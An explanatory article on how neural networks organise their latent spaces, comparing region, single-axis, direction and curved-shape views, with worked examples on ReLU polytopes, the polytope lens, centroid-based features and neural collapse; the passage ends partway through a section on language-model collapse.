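# How neural networks organise latent spaces: regions, single dimensions and distributed directions

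## Latent spaces and four ways a network could use one

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another. In the simplest kind of layer, each new number comes from a unit (or neuron) that multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples, and nobody decides in advance what each unit will stand for.

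An input's activation at a layer is the list of numbers the layer produces for it. A layer with 768 units produces 768 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a 768-dimensional space called the layer's latent space. With three units, the space would be like a room, and every possible input would have a place in it. Many image generators also have a latent space, but they start from a point in it, given by a list of numbers called a code, and turn that into a picture. In a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, the layers share one running vector for each piece of text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this "residual stream" as a sum to which every layer adds its output.

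An axis is one coordinate of the latent space, such as the output of a single neuron. A direction is any line through the space, and most directions combine many axes, as north-east combines north and east. A region is a connected part of the space whose points share a meaning or that the network treats alike.

Researchers use three main tools to study these spaces. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input from its activation. The usual linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates and predicts that the property is present if the sum exceeds a threshold. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its training penalises both the reconstruction error and the size of the coefficients, which drives most coefficients to zero. Researchers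 then inspect the inputs that activate a given direction to work out what it stands for. Steering means changing an activation during a run, usually by adding a multiple of one direction, and observing the effect on the output. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts a well-known case in which researchers strengthened one SAE direction in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and its answers turned towards the Golden Gate Bridge.

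In their usual form, all three tools work with directions. Lee and colleagues point out that many papers assume linear structure to justify a linear method, and that a researcher who never tries a non-linear alternative cannot rule out that one would have worked better. A successful linear probe is therefore weaker evidence for the direction view than it may seem.

### The four views

On the first view, a concept is a region, and the region an activation falls into determines which concept it represents. On the second, each concept has its own axis. On the third, a concept is a direction spread across many axes, and the distance along it gives the concept's strength. On the fourth, some concepts are curves, surfaces or other shapes that no single line can capture.

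Each of these has examples in real networks. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists language models in which the sentiment of a film review follows a direction and the days of the week form a circle, and a vision model in which closeness to central points describes handwritten digits. It is still unclear how much of a network's behaviour each view explains, and a small example shows why this is hard to settle by inspection.

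### Eight corners of a cube

A layer with three units could represent objects that have three two-valued attributes: large or small, red or blue, ball or box. It could place each kind of object at a corner of a cube, with coordinates of +1 for large, red and ball, and −1 for small, blue and box. A large red ball would then sit at (1, 1, 1) and a small blue box at (−1, −1, −1).

The network could store eight prototypes, one at each corner, and assign every activation to the nearest, which would divide the space into eight cells. Alternatively, it could store no prototypes and only check the sign of each coordinate. A positive first coordinate would mean large, a positive second coordinate would mean red, and a positive third coordinate would mean ball. There are eight patterns of signs, so this would also give eight cells.

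They are the same eight cells. The squared distance from an activation *x* to a corner *p* is |*x*|² − 2*x·p* + |*p*|². The first term does not depend on the corner, and the last equals 3 for all of them, so the nearest corner is the one with the largest value of *x·p* = *x*₁*p*₁ + *x*₂*p*₂ + *x*₃*p*₃. That sum is largest when every coordinate of *p* has the same sign as the matching coordinate of *x*. An activation at (0.2, −0.9, 0.4) is a large blue ball by either method. A complete map of which activations get which label would not tell the two networks apart. (The eight corners also lie on a sphere, so even the friends of curved shapes could claim the picture.)

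The coincidence extends beyond cubes. A threshold along any direction splits the space in two at a flat boundary, and several thresholds together divide it into cells. Conversely, the boundary between two prototypes is flat and perpendicular to the line joining them, so every pair of prototypes defines a direction. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, illustrate a case with two concepts of twenty values each, where the boundaries between values divide the surface of a sphere into 400 cells, one for each combination. Directions and regions can therefore coexist in the same network, so finding one doesn't rule out the other.

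The two schemes produce the cells differently. With twenty attributes instead of three, the prototype scheme needs 2²⁰ prototypes, a little over a million, while the sign scheme needs twenty thresholds. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) generalise this in *Representation Learning*. In clustering, nearest-neighbour methods and decision trees, the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of regions distinguished. A distributed representation, in which each concept involves many units and each unit takes part in many concepts, can distinguish exponentially more regions with the same number of parameters, because it reuses each parameter in distant regions.

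This saving comes with limits, which the textbook *Deep Learning* describes in its chapter *Representation Learning*. In a space of *d* dimensions, *n* flat boundaries make at most C(*n*,0) + C(*n*,1) + … + C(*n*,*d*) regions, where C(*n*,*j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* things out of *n*. Three boundaries in three dimensions can make 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8 regions, the cells of the cube, but three lines in a plane make at most seven, so at least one combination of attributes has no region. A linear classifier on top of the attributes also cannot assign every possible labelling to the cells. For example, it cannot put red balls and blue boxes in one class and red boxes and blue balls in the other. A prototype scheme can, because each cell has its own label, but what it learns about one cell does not carry over to other cells.

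The dispute is over which description explains what networks learn and do. Lee and colleagues distinguish between whether a concept takes a given form in the activations and whether later computation uses it in that form. A network might well represent a concept along a direction that its later layers don't use.

### Tests that separate the views

One test is to train on seven corners of the cube and leave out the eighth, the large red ball at (1, 1, 1). A prototype learner then has seven prototypes. The three nearest to the large red ball are all at distance 2, and each has exactly one attribute wrong, so the learner makes an error whichever it picks. A learner with one threshold per attribute still has training examples of large and small objects, red and blue ones, and balls and boxes. For each attribute, the plane that leaves the widest gap between the two groups is the same as before,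 so all three planes classify the new object correctly.

In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) applied this test to 1,378 neurons they recorded in two monkeys during a task with eight conditions. The conditions differed in three variables: which of two sets of rules applied, whether a correct response earned a reward, and which action was correct. The team trained linear decoders, in effect probes, on some conditions and tested them on others. Shortly after an image appeared, a decoder trained on all the conditions identified which set of rules applied from activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but decoders tested on conditions withheld from training did no better than chance.

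The same contrast appeared in a small artificial network that Bernardi and colleagues trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was above 4. Eight digits can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. An ordinary linear probe could learn all 35 splits almost perfectly from the last hidden layer, but only probes for the two splits the network had trained on also worked on digits left out of the probe's training.

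Passing the test is evidence against a separate region for each combination, but it does not rule out the region view entirely, because many combinations could share a broad region, such as a half-space. If all large objects form one tight cluster and all small objects another, a decoder for size will also succeed on withheld combinations, as Bernardi and colleagues note, but colour and shape are then lost.

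Uselis and colleagues prove a stricter result for yes-or-no concepts. They assume that linear classifiers, trained in the standard way on a suitable subset of combinations, label all the others correctly, and that their predictions do not depend on which suitable subset was used. Under these assumptions, each activation must be a sum of one part per concept, and the direction that separates "yes" from "no" for one concept must be at right angles to the directions for the others. With three concepts, the activations must form the corners of a box. The proof shows what reading concepts by directions requires, but because it assumes linear classifiers, it does not show that networks have to read concepts that way.

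In CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three families of real image models, Uselis and colleagues found that sums of this kind account for about 40 to 60% of the relevant variation in the activations, compared with 12 to 42% for a random baseline. Models with more of this structure also did better on unseen combinations. A box is a reasonable first approximation of these spaces, but much of what they contain does not fit it.

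In these studies the researchers withheld combinations from the decoder, but the network itself may have been trained on all of them. A stricter test withholds them from the network. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) provides a framework for this with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The framework treats combinations of attributes as the nodes of a graph and joins those that differ in only one attribute. For three yes-or-no attributes, this gives the corners and edges of the cube.

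How well such a model handles withheld combinations depends heavily on how many combinations it saw in training. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), which tested four shapes and eight colours, accuracy on withheld combinations rose from 38.4% when training covered a quarter of the combinations to 100% when it covered three quarters. Size and shape were harder to combine. Even at three-quarters coverage, the models got the size right in only 72.3% of cases, and most errors were the correct shape at the wrong size. A pure store of prototypes would fail on withheld combinations at any coverage, so these models share something between combinations, but they need many examples to do so reliably.

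Another test is to move along the line between two corners, from the small red ball at (−1, 1, 1) to the large red ball at (1, 1, 1), changing only the first coordinate. If the network responds only to the region, the output should stay constant until the path crosses zero, then jump to a new value and stay there. If it responds to the distance along a direction, the output should change steadily and keep changing beyond the corner. The point (2, 1, 1) would then be a very large red ball, whereas under the prototype scheme it would still be an ordinary large one. Steering experiments follow paths of this kind. The prediction is different for curved shapes. If the days of the week lie on a circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the inside, where there are no days, and only the path along the arc passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

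A network that measures a direction and then applies a steep threshold to it can also produce a flat stretch, a jump and another flat stretch. Real inputs may also never produce activations like those in the middle of the path. Bengio and colleagues list a common assumption about data that a straight line between examples of different classes crosses an area where examples are rare. If the same is true of activations, odd behaviour halfway along the path may be poor evidence of how the network handles normal activations.

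The last test is to rotate the cube by 45 degrees in the plane of the first two axes, which represent size and colour. The first coordinate is then 0 for both large red and small blue objects, and the second is 0 for both large blue and small red ones, so a threshold on either axis can no longer separate large objects from small ones. The sum of the two coordinates still can, because it is about 1.41 for every large object and −1.41 for every small one. Size therefore still has a direction, but that direction is now a mixture of the two axes. Rotation also leaves all distances unchanged, so the prototypes still work and a circle would still be a circle. The test therefore distinguishes the view that each concept has its own axis from the other three, but cannot help choose among those three.

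Whether a single dimension is likely to represent a concept also depends on where it is in the network. In the hidden layer of a transformer's feed-forward blocks, a fixed non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the space would change what the network computes. Barez and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis, and a single neuron there has some chance of representing a single concept. No operation singles out the axes of the residual stream in the same way. One could rotate that space, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get the same outputs, so nothing in the architecture favours aligning concepts with the axes.

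## Regions made by the network's own computation

The non-linear function that gives a feed-forward layer its privileged axes also divides the layer's input space into regions. The simplest such function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with zero. A ReLU neuron applies it to the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called the bias. The points where this total is zero form a flat boundary, with the neuron on at one side and off at the other. The best reason for treating regions as basic is that every ReLU network has these boundaries, whether or not researchers find meaningful directions in it, and that the set of neurons that are on at a point determines exactly which calculation the network does there.

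### Two neurons in a plane

Take a layer with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and two ReLU neurons:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

The first neuron switches on at the line *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 1 and the second at the line *x*₁ = *x*₂. The two lines cross at (0.5, 0.5) and divide the plane into four cells.

| Neurons on | A point in the cell | Output (*h*₁, *h*₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
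| First only | (1, 2) | (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, 0) |
| Second only | (0, −1) | (0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) |
| Both | (2, 1) | (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, *x*₁ − *x*₂) |

Within each cell, called a linear region or polytope, the output is an affine function of the input, so each output coordinate is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The functions of neighbouring cells agree along their shared boundary. On the line *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 1, for instance, *h*₁ is zero from both sides. The output therefore changes slope at the boundary, whereas the output of a store of prototypes would jump. Two points in the same polytope go through the same calculation but do not necessarily get the same output.

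A second layer adds boundaries that bend. For example, a second-layer neuron that computes max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1) has its boundary where *h*₁ + *h*₂ = 1. This is the line *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 2 in the cell where only the first neuron is on, *x*₁ = 1 where both are on, and *x*₁ − *x*₂ = 1 where only the second is on. In the input plane, the boundary runs from the upper left to (1, 1), straight down to (1, 0), and then towards the lower left. There are now seven cells, because the boundary splits each of the original four except the one where both first-layer neurons are off.

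The affine map for any cell of a deeper network is easy to calculate. In *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) set the weights and bias of every inactive neuron to zero and multiply out what remains. The shapes of the cells are harder to work out, because each layer's boundaries fold wherever they cross the boundaries of earlier layers. Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024), in *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, illustrate this with a five-layer network that distinguishes photographs of Egyptian cats from those of tabbies. Its decision boundary is flat at the final layer, but in the 4,096-dimensional input space it is heavily folded and runs through a very large number of cells. A concept can therefore be one direction with a threshold in a late layer and a folded region in an early one.

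### How many cells there are

The formula for the maximum number of regions that *n* flat boundaries can make in *d* dimensions also gives the maximum number of cells for a layer of *n* neurons with *d* inputs. For ten neurons with three inputs, it gives C(10,0) + C(10,1) + C(10,2) + C(10,3) = 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176. The formula follows from adding the boundaries one at a time. Nine planes make at most 130 cells. The tenth plane crosses the others in at most nine lines, which divide it into at most 1 + 9 + 36 = 46 pieces. Each piece splits one cell in two, so the total rises to at most 176. Ten neurons have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible on-off patterns, so at least 848 of them occur nowhere in the space.

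A feed-forward block in the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons. A ReLU layer of that size could make more than 10⁷⁰⁰ cells.

Depth can raise the number of linear regions much further. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, explain this as folding. A layer that computes the absolute values of two inputs maps all four quadrants of the plane onto one. Any boundary the next layer makes in that quadrant then appears, mirrored, in all four quadrants of the original plane, and a further layer can fold the result again. For two inputs and three layers of six neurons, their formula shows that some choice of weights gives at least 1,782 linear regions, while a single layer with the same eighteen neurons can make at most 172.

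These counts are what a network could reach with well-chosen weights. Trained networks have far fewer regions, according to Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*. They proved that with random initial weights, the average number of regions along a line through the input space grows in proportion to the number of neurons, however the neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron's weighted sum rises and falls only moderately along the line, so it crosses the neuron's threshold only a few times. Networks with exponentially many regions exist but are fragile. For example, one design uses 3*n* + 4 neurons to make a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth, and adding a little random noise to the weights destroys most of the teeth.

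Hanin and Rolnick then trained networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The number of regions along a line started close to the number of neurons, dipped early in training, then recovered, staying near its initial value throughout. In a companion paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), they trained networks to memorise random labels for random points in a plane, a task where extra regions should help. A network with three layers of 32 neurons started with about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and training increased this by no more than a small constant factor. They conclude that a deep network's division of its input space is not much more complex than that of a shallow network with the same number of neurons.

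The number of cells is still vast in a space of many dimensions, because the number of inputs is the exponent in the count. The cells are also small. In the MNIST experiments, the distance from a point to the nearest boundary stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons. Any training set could reach only a tiny fraction of such cells, so a single polytope is a poor candidate for a concept. The regions in which a language model's output stays stable are far larger. If polytopes carry meaning, they must do so in groups. Sattelberg and colleagues found some support for this when they clustered the linear regions of digit classifiers and kept much of the networks' accuracy. Many regions were redundant, so the raw count was a poor guide to a network's complexity.

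The training objective also affects how finely a network divides its space. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) compared networks trained on labelled images with self-supervised networks, which learn without labels by producing similar outputs for two altered copies of an image. They counted the regions in a plane through three examples. On MNIST, an ordinary classifier had 12,817 regions and 88.0% accuracy, while the self-supervised method SimCLR had 4,297 regions and 83.5% accuracy. On FashionMNIST, which has pictures of clothes instead of digits, the classifier had 78,178 regions and 80.1% accuracy, while SimCLR had 8,080 regions and 75.7% accuracy.

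Muthivhi and van Zyl suggest that pulling two copies of an image together makes them share on-off patterns, which merges regions, while pushing different images apart creates new ones. This would fit the region view well, since the regions would reflect what the network has learned to treat as the same. But some of the reduction in regions came with lower accuracy, and another self-supervised method, MoCo, had twice as many regions as SimCLR on MNIST and reached only 66.4% accuracy. Having fewer regions was not reliably associated with better or worse representations.

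### Cells as weighted prototypes

Since 2018, Randall Balestriero and Richard Baraniuk have developed a theory that treats neural networks as splines, which are functions made of simple pieces that join without gaps. The theory links polytopes exactly to the prototype scheme, which assigns each activation to the nearest prototype. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues, 2019) proves that the cells of a ReLU layer follow the same rule with a correction to the squared distance. Each cell has a point called its centroid, *μ*, and a number called its radius, *r*, and an input *x* belongs to the cell for which |*x* − *μ*|² − *r* is smallest. Geometers call this division a power diagram.

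For a ReLU layer, the centroid *μ* of a cell is the sum of the weight vectors of the neurons that are on in it. If *B* is the sum of their biases, the radius is |*μ*|² + 2*B*. The squared distance from *x* to the centroid, minus the radius, is then |*x*|² − 2(*x·μ* + *B*), so the cell that contains *x* is the one with the largest value of *x·μ* + *B*. In the worked example, the centroids are (0, 0) when neither neuron is on, (1, 1) for the first alone, (1, −1) for the second alone, and (2, 0) for both. At the input (2, 1), the values of *x·μ* + *B* are 0, 2, 1 and 3 in the same order. The largest is for the cell where both neurons are on, and both are on at that input.

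These prototypes depend on each other. The centroid for both neurons is the sum of the centroids for each alone, and in general a layer builds all its centroids by adding up the same few weight vectors. As Balestriero and colleagues point out, changing one neuron alters many cells at once, and it is usually impossible to adjust one region without changing others, so the cells are unlike a list of stored examples. The region view's mathematics therefore includes the same parameter sharing that makes distributed representations efficient.

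In a deep network, each layer subdivides the cells of the layers before it, but every final cell still has a centroid. The centroid is the sum of the rows of the Jacobian, a table with one row per output that shows how much that output changes for a small change in each input. In the cell where both neurons are on, the rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which again add up to (2, 0). Software can compute this sum without working out the cells, and *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) notes that this is possible even for transformers.

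A cell's centroid need not be at the cell's centre or even inside the cell, so the name can mislead. If the first neuron's bias changes from −1 to −3, all four centroids stay where they were. But the cell where both neurons are on now contains only points with *x*₁ + *x*₂ greater than 3, so its centroid, (2, 0), lies outside it. A centroid describes what the network does in a cell, but locating the cell also requires the radius.

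### The polytope lens

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) made the first sustained case for polytopes as the unit of interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside. Other researchers had clustered the on-off patterns of a small network that classified digits as early as 2015, but work on language models had concentrated on neurons and directions.

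Black and colleagues criticised the use of directions because a direction's meaning can depend on scale. They multiplied an image classifier's activation for a picture of a cougar by a growing factor. The direction stayed the same, but the classifier's answer changed to cheetah because the larger activation had turned later neurons on or off. A direction therefore keeps its meaning only within some range, which the direction view on its own does not specify. They proposed using polytope boundaries to define that range.

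Black and colleagues label each polytope with a spline code, a string with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off, over one or more layers. The codes of two neighbouring polytopes differ for one neuron, so their affine maps are similar unless that neuron has unusually large weights. On this account, a feature is a group of nearby polytopes with similar maps. They tested three predictions of this account on the image classifier InceptionV1, and one of them also on GPT-2 small.

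"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" first predicts that a direction with several unrelated meanings passes through several regions with one meaning each. Most clusters of activations did have a single meaning, such as a type of animal in the classifier, or strings of DNA and particular emotional states in GPT-2. Clustering the spline codes alone, which record no magnitudes, grouped "http" with "https" in one cluster and different terms for the patients in medical trials in another. An experiment meant to show the limits of directions extracted 64 of them from a middle layer of GPT-2 by a standard factorisation method, but most of these also had a single meaning, which held across many polytopes.

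The second prediction was that boundaries are denser between activations with different meanings. To measure density, Black and colleagues counted the positions where two activations' spline codes differ and divided by the distance between the activations. The density was higher between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small, but it grew towards the output. It was absent in an untrained network, so it resulted from training.

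Their third prediction, that a direction loses its meaning where it crosses many boundaries, was only half right. As an activation shrank towards zero, it passed through a dense shell of boundaries roughly halfway to the origin. As it grew, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, but the predicted class often still changed. The boundaries seem to mark the inner end of the range over which a direction keeps its meaning, but not the outer end.

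Many networks develop massive activations, a few coordinates hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) argue that these push activations into large polytopes, far from the nearest boundaries. An activation's distance from a neuron's boundary is the size of the neuron's weighted sum plus bias, divided by the length of its weight vector. One huge coordinate can make this distance large for every neuron in the layer, provided the neurons' other weights do not cancel its effect.

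To test the idea, they set the four largest coordinates to zero in a small language model they had trained on Shakespeare. The number of boundaries near a typical data point rose from 11.7 to 43.1. The share of predictions that survived an adversarial attack, a small change chosen to alter the output, fell from 59% to 2%. Removing four random coordinates had almost no effect on either measure. Removing the largest coordinates also reduced the model's accuracy from 63% to 26%, so some of the fragility may be due to general damage. Still, the result links the layout of the cells to behaviour more closely than the differences in boundary density do.

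### Objections to polytopes as units of meaning

The polytope lens drew criticism as soon as it appeared. One critic objected that a network with random weights also consists of polytopes. Any ReLU network must compute one affine map per polytope, so this property is not evidence that polytopes are the right unit for understanding what a network has learned. The comparisons with untrained networks partly address the objection, since the extra boundaries between classes and the dense shell appear only with training. But the effect is small and leaves most of the boundaries unexplained.

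The clustering results face a similar difficulty, because almost any view would predict that similar inputs have similar activations. A sharper test would take one direction with several meanings and check whether the activations for each meaning fall in a separate range, using only their positions along that direction. Separate ranges would be hard to explain without regions, but Black and colleagues did not report such a test.

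The critic who raised the point about random networks also argued that the direction view had never assumed that the whole network is linear. A linear layer can only carry over or mix existing directions. Non-linear layers are useful because they turn one set of meaningful directions into another, and a researcher can read the directions before and after the layer. The critic's example was a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, which researchers had explained in this way. Researchers can give this kind of explanation without mentioning polytopes, even though the non-linear layer has them.

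The same critic pointed out that transformers rescale the residual stream to a roughly constant length each time a layer reads it, by a factor that depends on the whole activation. Rescaling would preserve a feature that was a direction but could move the activation into a different polytope, so training should favour representing features as directions. One of the lens's authors agreed that this was reasonable but replied that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. If every boundary passes through the origin, every polytope extends outwards without limit, and the polytopes are in effect directions.

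Hanin and Rolnick had already proved that in a ReLU network whose biases are all zero, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number and does not switch any neuron on or off. Each cell is therefore a cone with its tip at the origin. In the worked example, dropping the −1 from the first neuron makes both lines pass through (0, 0), and the four cells become four wedges. The points (2, 1) and (20, 10) are in the same wedge, and the output at the second is ten times the output at the first.

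The reply only partly resolves the disagreement. A wedge in this example covers a quarter of the directions in the plane, so it corresponds to a range of directions rather than a single one. Real networks also have biases, and Hanin and Rolnick note that as these grow during training, so does the zone around the origin in which cells are bounded.

The hardest question for the polytope lens was how to break an activation into separate features. Suppose one direction in an image model stands for a duck and another for sunny weather. Adding the two gives an activation for a duck on a sunny day, but there is no obvious way to add two polytopes. Black and colleagues conceded much of this in the paper. They noted that sorting activations into *N* clusters is like having a dictionary of *N* directions of which only one can be active at a time, and that useful descriptions should allow several features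 at once. They were unsure whether the benefits of their approach outweighed its drawbacks. In the discussion, one author suggested looking for directions among spline codes, which would describe features as recurring sets of neurons that switch together.

### Directions among centroids

In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) propose that features are directions in the space of centroids instead of activations. For each input, they compute the centroid of its cell from the Jacobian, then apply the usual tools, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, to the centroids. Two inputs share a feature if the network processes them with similar affine maps, wherever their activations lie. Collecting centroids takes 10 to 15% longer than collecting activations.

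Their case against using activations rests on a lemma about two sets of inputs with different characteristics, such as cats with whiskers and cars without. If a ReLU network represents the two sets as distinct features, some layer must separate their activations along a direction, but such a separation does not guarantee that the network represents them as distinct features. A later layer may have weights of zero, or biases so negative that no neuron turns on, which removes the difference before it reaches the output. The lemma makes precise the familiar worry that a probe may find information that the network does not use.

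The proof of the first half is less secure. Walker and colleagues reason that the two sets must have different on-off patterns, so some neuron must be on for one set and off for the other, and its boundary separates them. But the patterns can differ without any such neuron. In the worked example, one set could occupy the cells where both neurons are on or both are off, and the other set could occupy the remaining two cells. The sets would then share no pattern, yet neither neuron would separate them. A later layer may well separate them, but showing this needs a further argument.

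Walker and colleagues addressed this worry most directly in an experiment on FashionMNIST images in ten artificial colours. They trained networks to recognise the type of clothing, varying how closely the colour matched the type, and then trained linear probes to read the colour from either the activations or the centroids. Probes on activations succeeded even when colour was random and so useless for the task, whereas probes on centroids succeeded only to the extent that colour helped the network recognise the clothing.

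This is an advantage, although it follows partly from the definition. A centroid summarises how outputs respond to changes in the input, so a property that leaves this response unchanged has little effect on the centroid. The summary also loses information, because all inputs in one polytope of a ReLU network have the same centroid, whatever their differences. Adding the rows of the Jacobian can also cancel opposite effects, so a cell in which one output rises exactly as another falls has the same centroid as a cell in which neither responds.

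Walker and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on DINOv2 and DINOv3, two generations of an image model that learns without labels. They used images from ten categories and compared a dictionary made from centroids with one made from activations. Linear probes classified new images better when they used the centroid features. More of the centroid features were also active on new images, though a feature can be active often without being meaningful. They then matched each DINOv2 feature with the most similar one in DINOv3. The centroid features had close matches, while many activation features had a best similarity of only about 0.4. They took the weak matches as a sign that the activation dictionaries contain artefacts, but the two models may instead store similar features in different positions.

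The evidence for language models is thinner. Earlier researchers had found a neuron in GPT-2 Large that makes the model produce the word "an". A score based on how much the centroid changes when a neuron is altered ranked this neuron in the top 0.2% of its layer, and computing the score did not require testing every neuron's effect on the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, Walker and colleagues trained probes to tell likely text from unlikely text, then applied them to true and false statements. Probes trained on centroids transferred better than probes trained on activations, but this does not show whether they detected truth or plausibility. Transformers also use smooth functions and attention, which do not divide the space neatly into polytopes, so a centroid describes only an approximate local map.

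Under this hypothesis, the objects are regions, which are organised by directions. However, the hypothesis does not yet cover where one region stops and the next begins, because that also depends on the power diagram's radii, which Walker and colleagues leave to future work. In the worked example, changing the first neuron's bias from −1 to −3 moved the cells by changing only the radii, and every centroid stayed in place.

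## Concepts as clusters and convex regions

The cells of a ReLU network are too small and too numerous to be concepts, but a concept could occupy a region made of many cells. An image classifier already groups cells in this way, since all the activations that lead it to answer "cat" form one set. That set is a union of polytopes, so it could have almost any shape, including several separate pieces. Supporters of the region view therefore need to make a claim about shape, and they usually propose that the regions are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it.

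### Conceptual spaces

The idea comes from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's theory of human concepts, described in *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning*. The theory holds that people sort information into domains such as colour, shape and force, and that each domain is a space with its own geometry. *Cognitive Metaphysics* gives the example of hearing. Sounds vary in pitch and loudness, so each sound is a point in a plane, and sounds that seem alike lie close together. A category is a region of such a space. In *Spaces in the Brain*, Balkenius and Gärdenfors (2016) describe convexity as a regular property of the categories people use for colours, tastes and vowels. One of their main arguments for it is that convex categories are easy to learn.

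Suppose a learner has seen four shades that people call red. Colour space has three dimensions, so the four shades are normally the corners of a tetrahedron. If the region for red is convex, every shade inside the tetrahedron must also be red, so the learner can classify infinitely many shades from four examples. If the region could have any shape, the examples would show only that those four shades are red. To classify shades outside the tetrahedron, the learner needs another rule, such as assigning each shade to the nearest prototype. This rule always produces convex regions, and it needs only one typical example per category to divide up the whole space.

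Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) point out in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* that the overlap of two convex regions is also convex. Someone who has learned "red" and "round" therefore gets a convex region for "red and round" without further examples, though the region for "red or round" need not be convex.

However, a concept can form a convex region in one layer of a network and not in another. Rotating, shifting or stretching a space keeps convex regions convex, but a non-linear layer can make a convex region non-convex, or a non-convex region convex.

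### Neural collapse

The clearest clusters appear in the last layer of image classifiers, where a linear classifier computes one score per class from the activation and picks the class with the highest. Training usually minimises a quantity called cross-entropy loss, which falls as the probability that the network gives to the correct class approaches 100%. The loss is still above zero when the network labels every training image correctly, so training can continue past that point. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens next. They trained 480 networks, using three architectures and seven datasets with the same number of images in every class, and found four changes that they named neural collapse:

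1. The activations of each class shrink towards their mean, until images of the same class have almost the same activation.
2. The class means, measured from their common average, become equally long and spread out until the angle between every pair is the same and as wide as possible.
3. The classifier's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
4. The classifier's choices come to match a simple rule, which is to pick the class with the nearest mean.

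The widest angle that every pair of class means can share depends on the number of classes, *C*. If *C* vectors of length 1 have the same cosine *c* between every pair, the squared length of their sum is *C* + *C*(*C* − 1)*c*. This cannot be negative, so *c* is at least −1/(*C* − 1). It equals that value when the vectors sum to zero, as class means do when measured from their average. With three classes, the cosine is −1/2 and the angle is 120 degrees. With ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees, and with the thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, it is barely more than 90.

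Suppose the class means for cats, dogs and horses each have length 1, and each class's weight vector equals its mean. A photograph produces the activation *h* = (0.3, 0.6).

| Class | Mean *μ* | Score *h·μ* | Squared distance from *h* to *μ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Dog | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Horse | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.67 | 2.79 |

"Dog" has both the highest score and the nearest mean. The two rules always agree here, as they did for the corners of the cube, because the means all have the same length. The three regions are wedges of 120 degrees that meet at the origin, and each class mean lies on the centre line of its wedge.

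Papyan and colleagues found that accuracy on new images and resistance to adversarial attacks improved as the collapse progressed. The collapse fits the region view mainly because, if all cat images have nearly the same activation, distance along the cat direction does not measure how cat-like an image is, as it would if the concept were a direction with a strength.

However, neural collapse concerns the last layer and the classes named in the training labels. Complete collapse would erase every difference between a tabby and a Siamese if both had the label "cat". It is therefore better evidence about how a network stores its answer than about the many concepts it may use on the way there. (Some image generators have the same equal-angle geometry.)

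### More tokens than dimensions

A language model is also a classifier, whose classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. The conditions for collapse are much less favourable, because *C* equally spaced class means need at least *C* − 1 dimensions. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The stories contain 29,233 different tokens, but the models had only 64 to 1,024 dimensions.

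The same text can also continue in different ways. More than half of the training sequences begin "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in only about three-quarters of those. The model's activation at that point is the same every time, so it belongs to the class for the comma and to the classes for the other continuations, which means those classes cannot all collapse to separate points.

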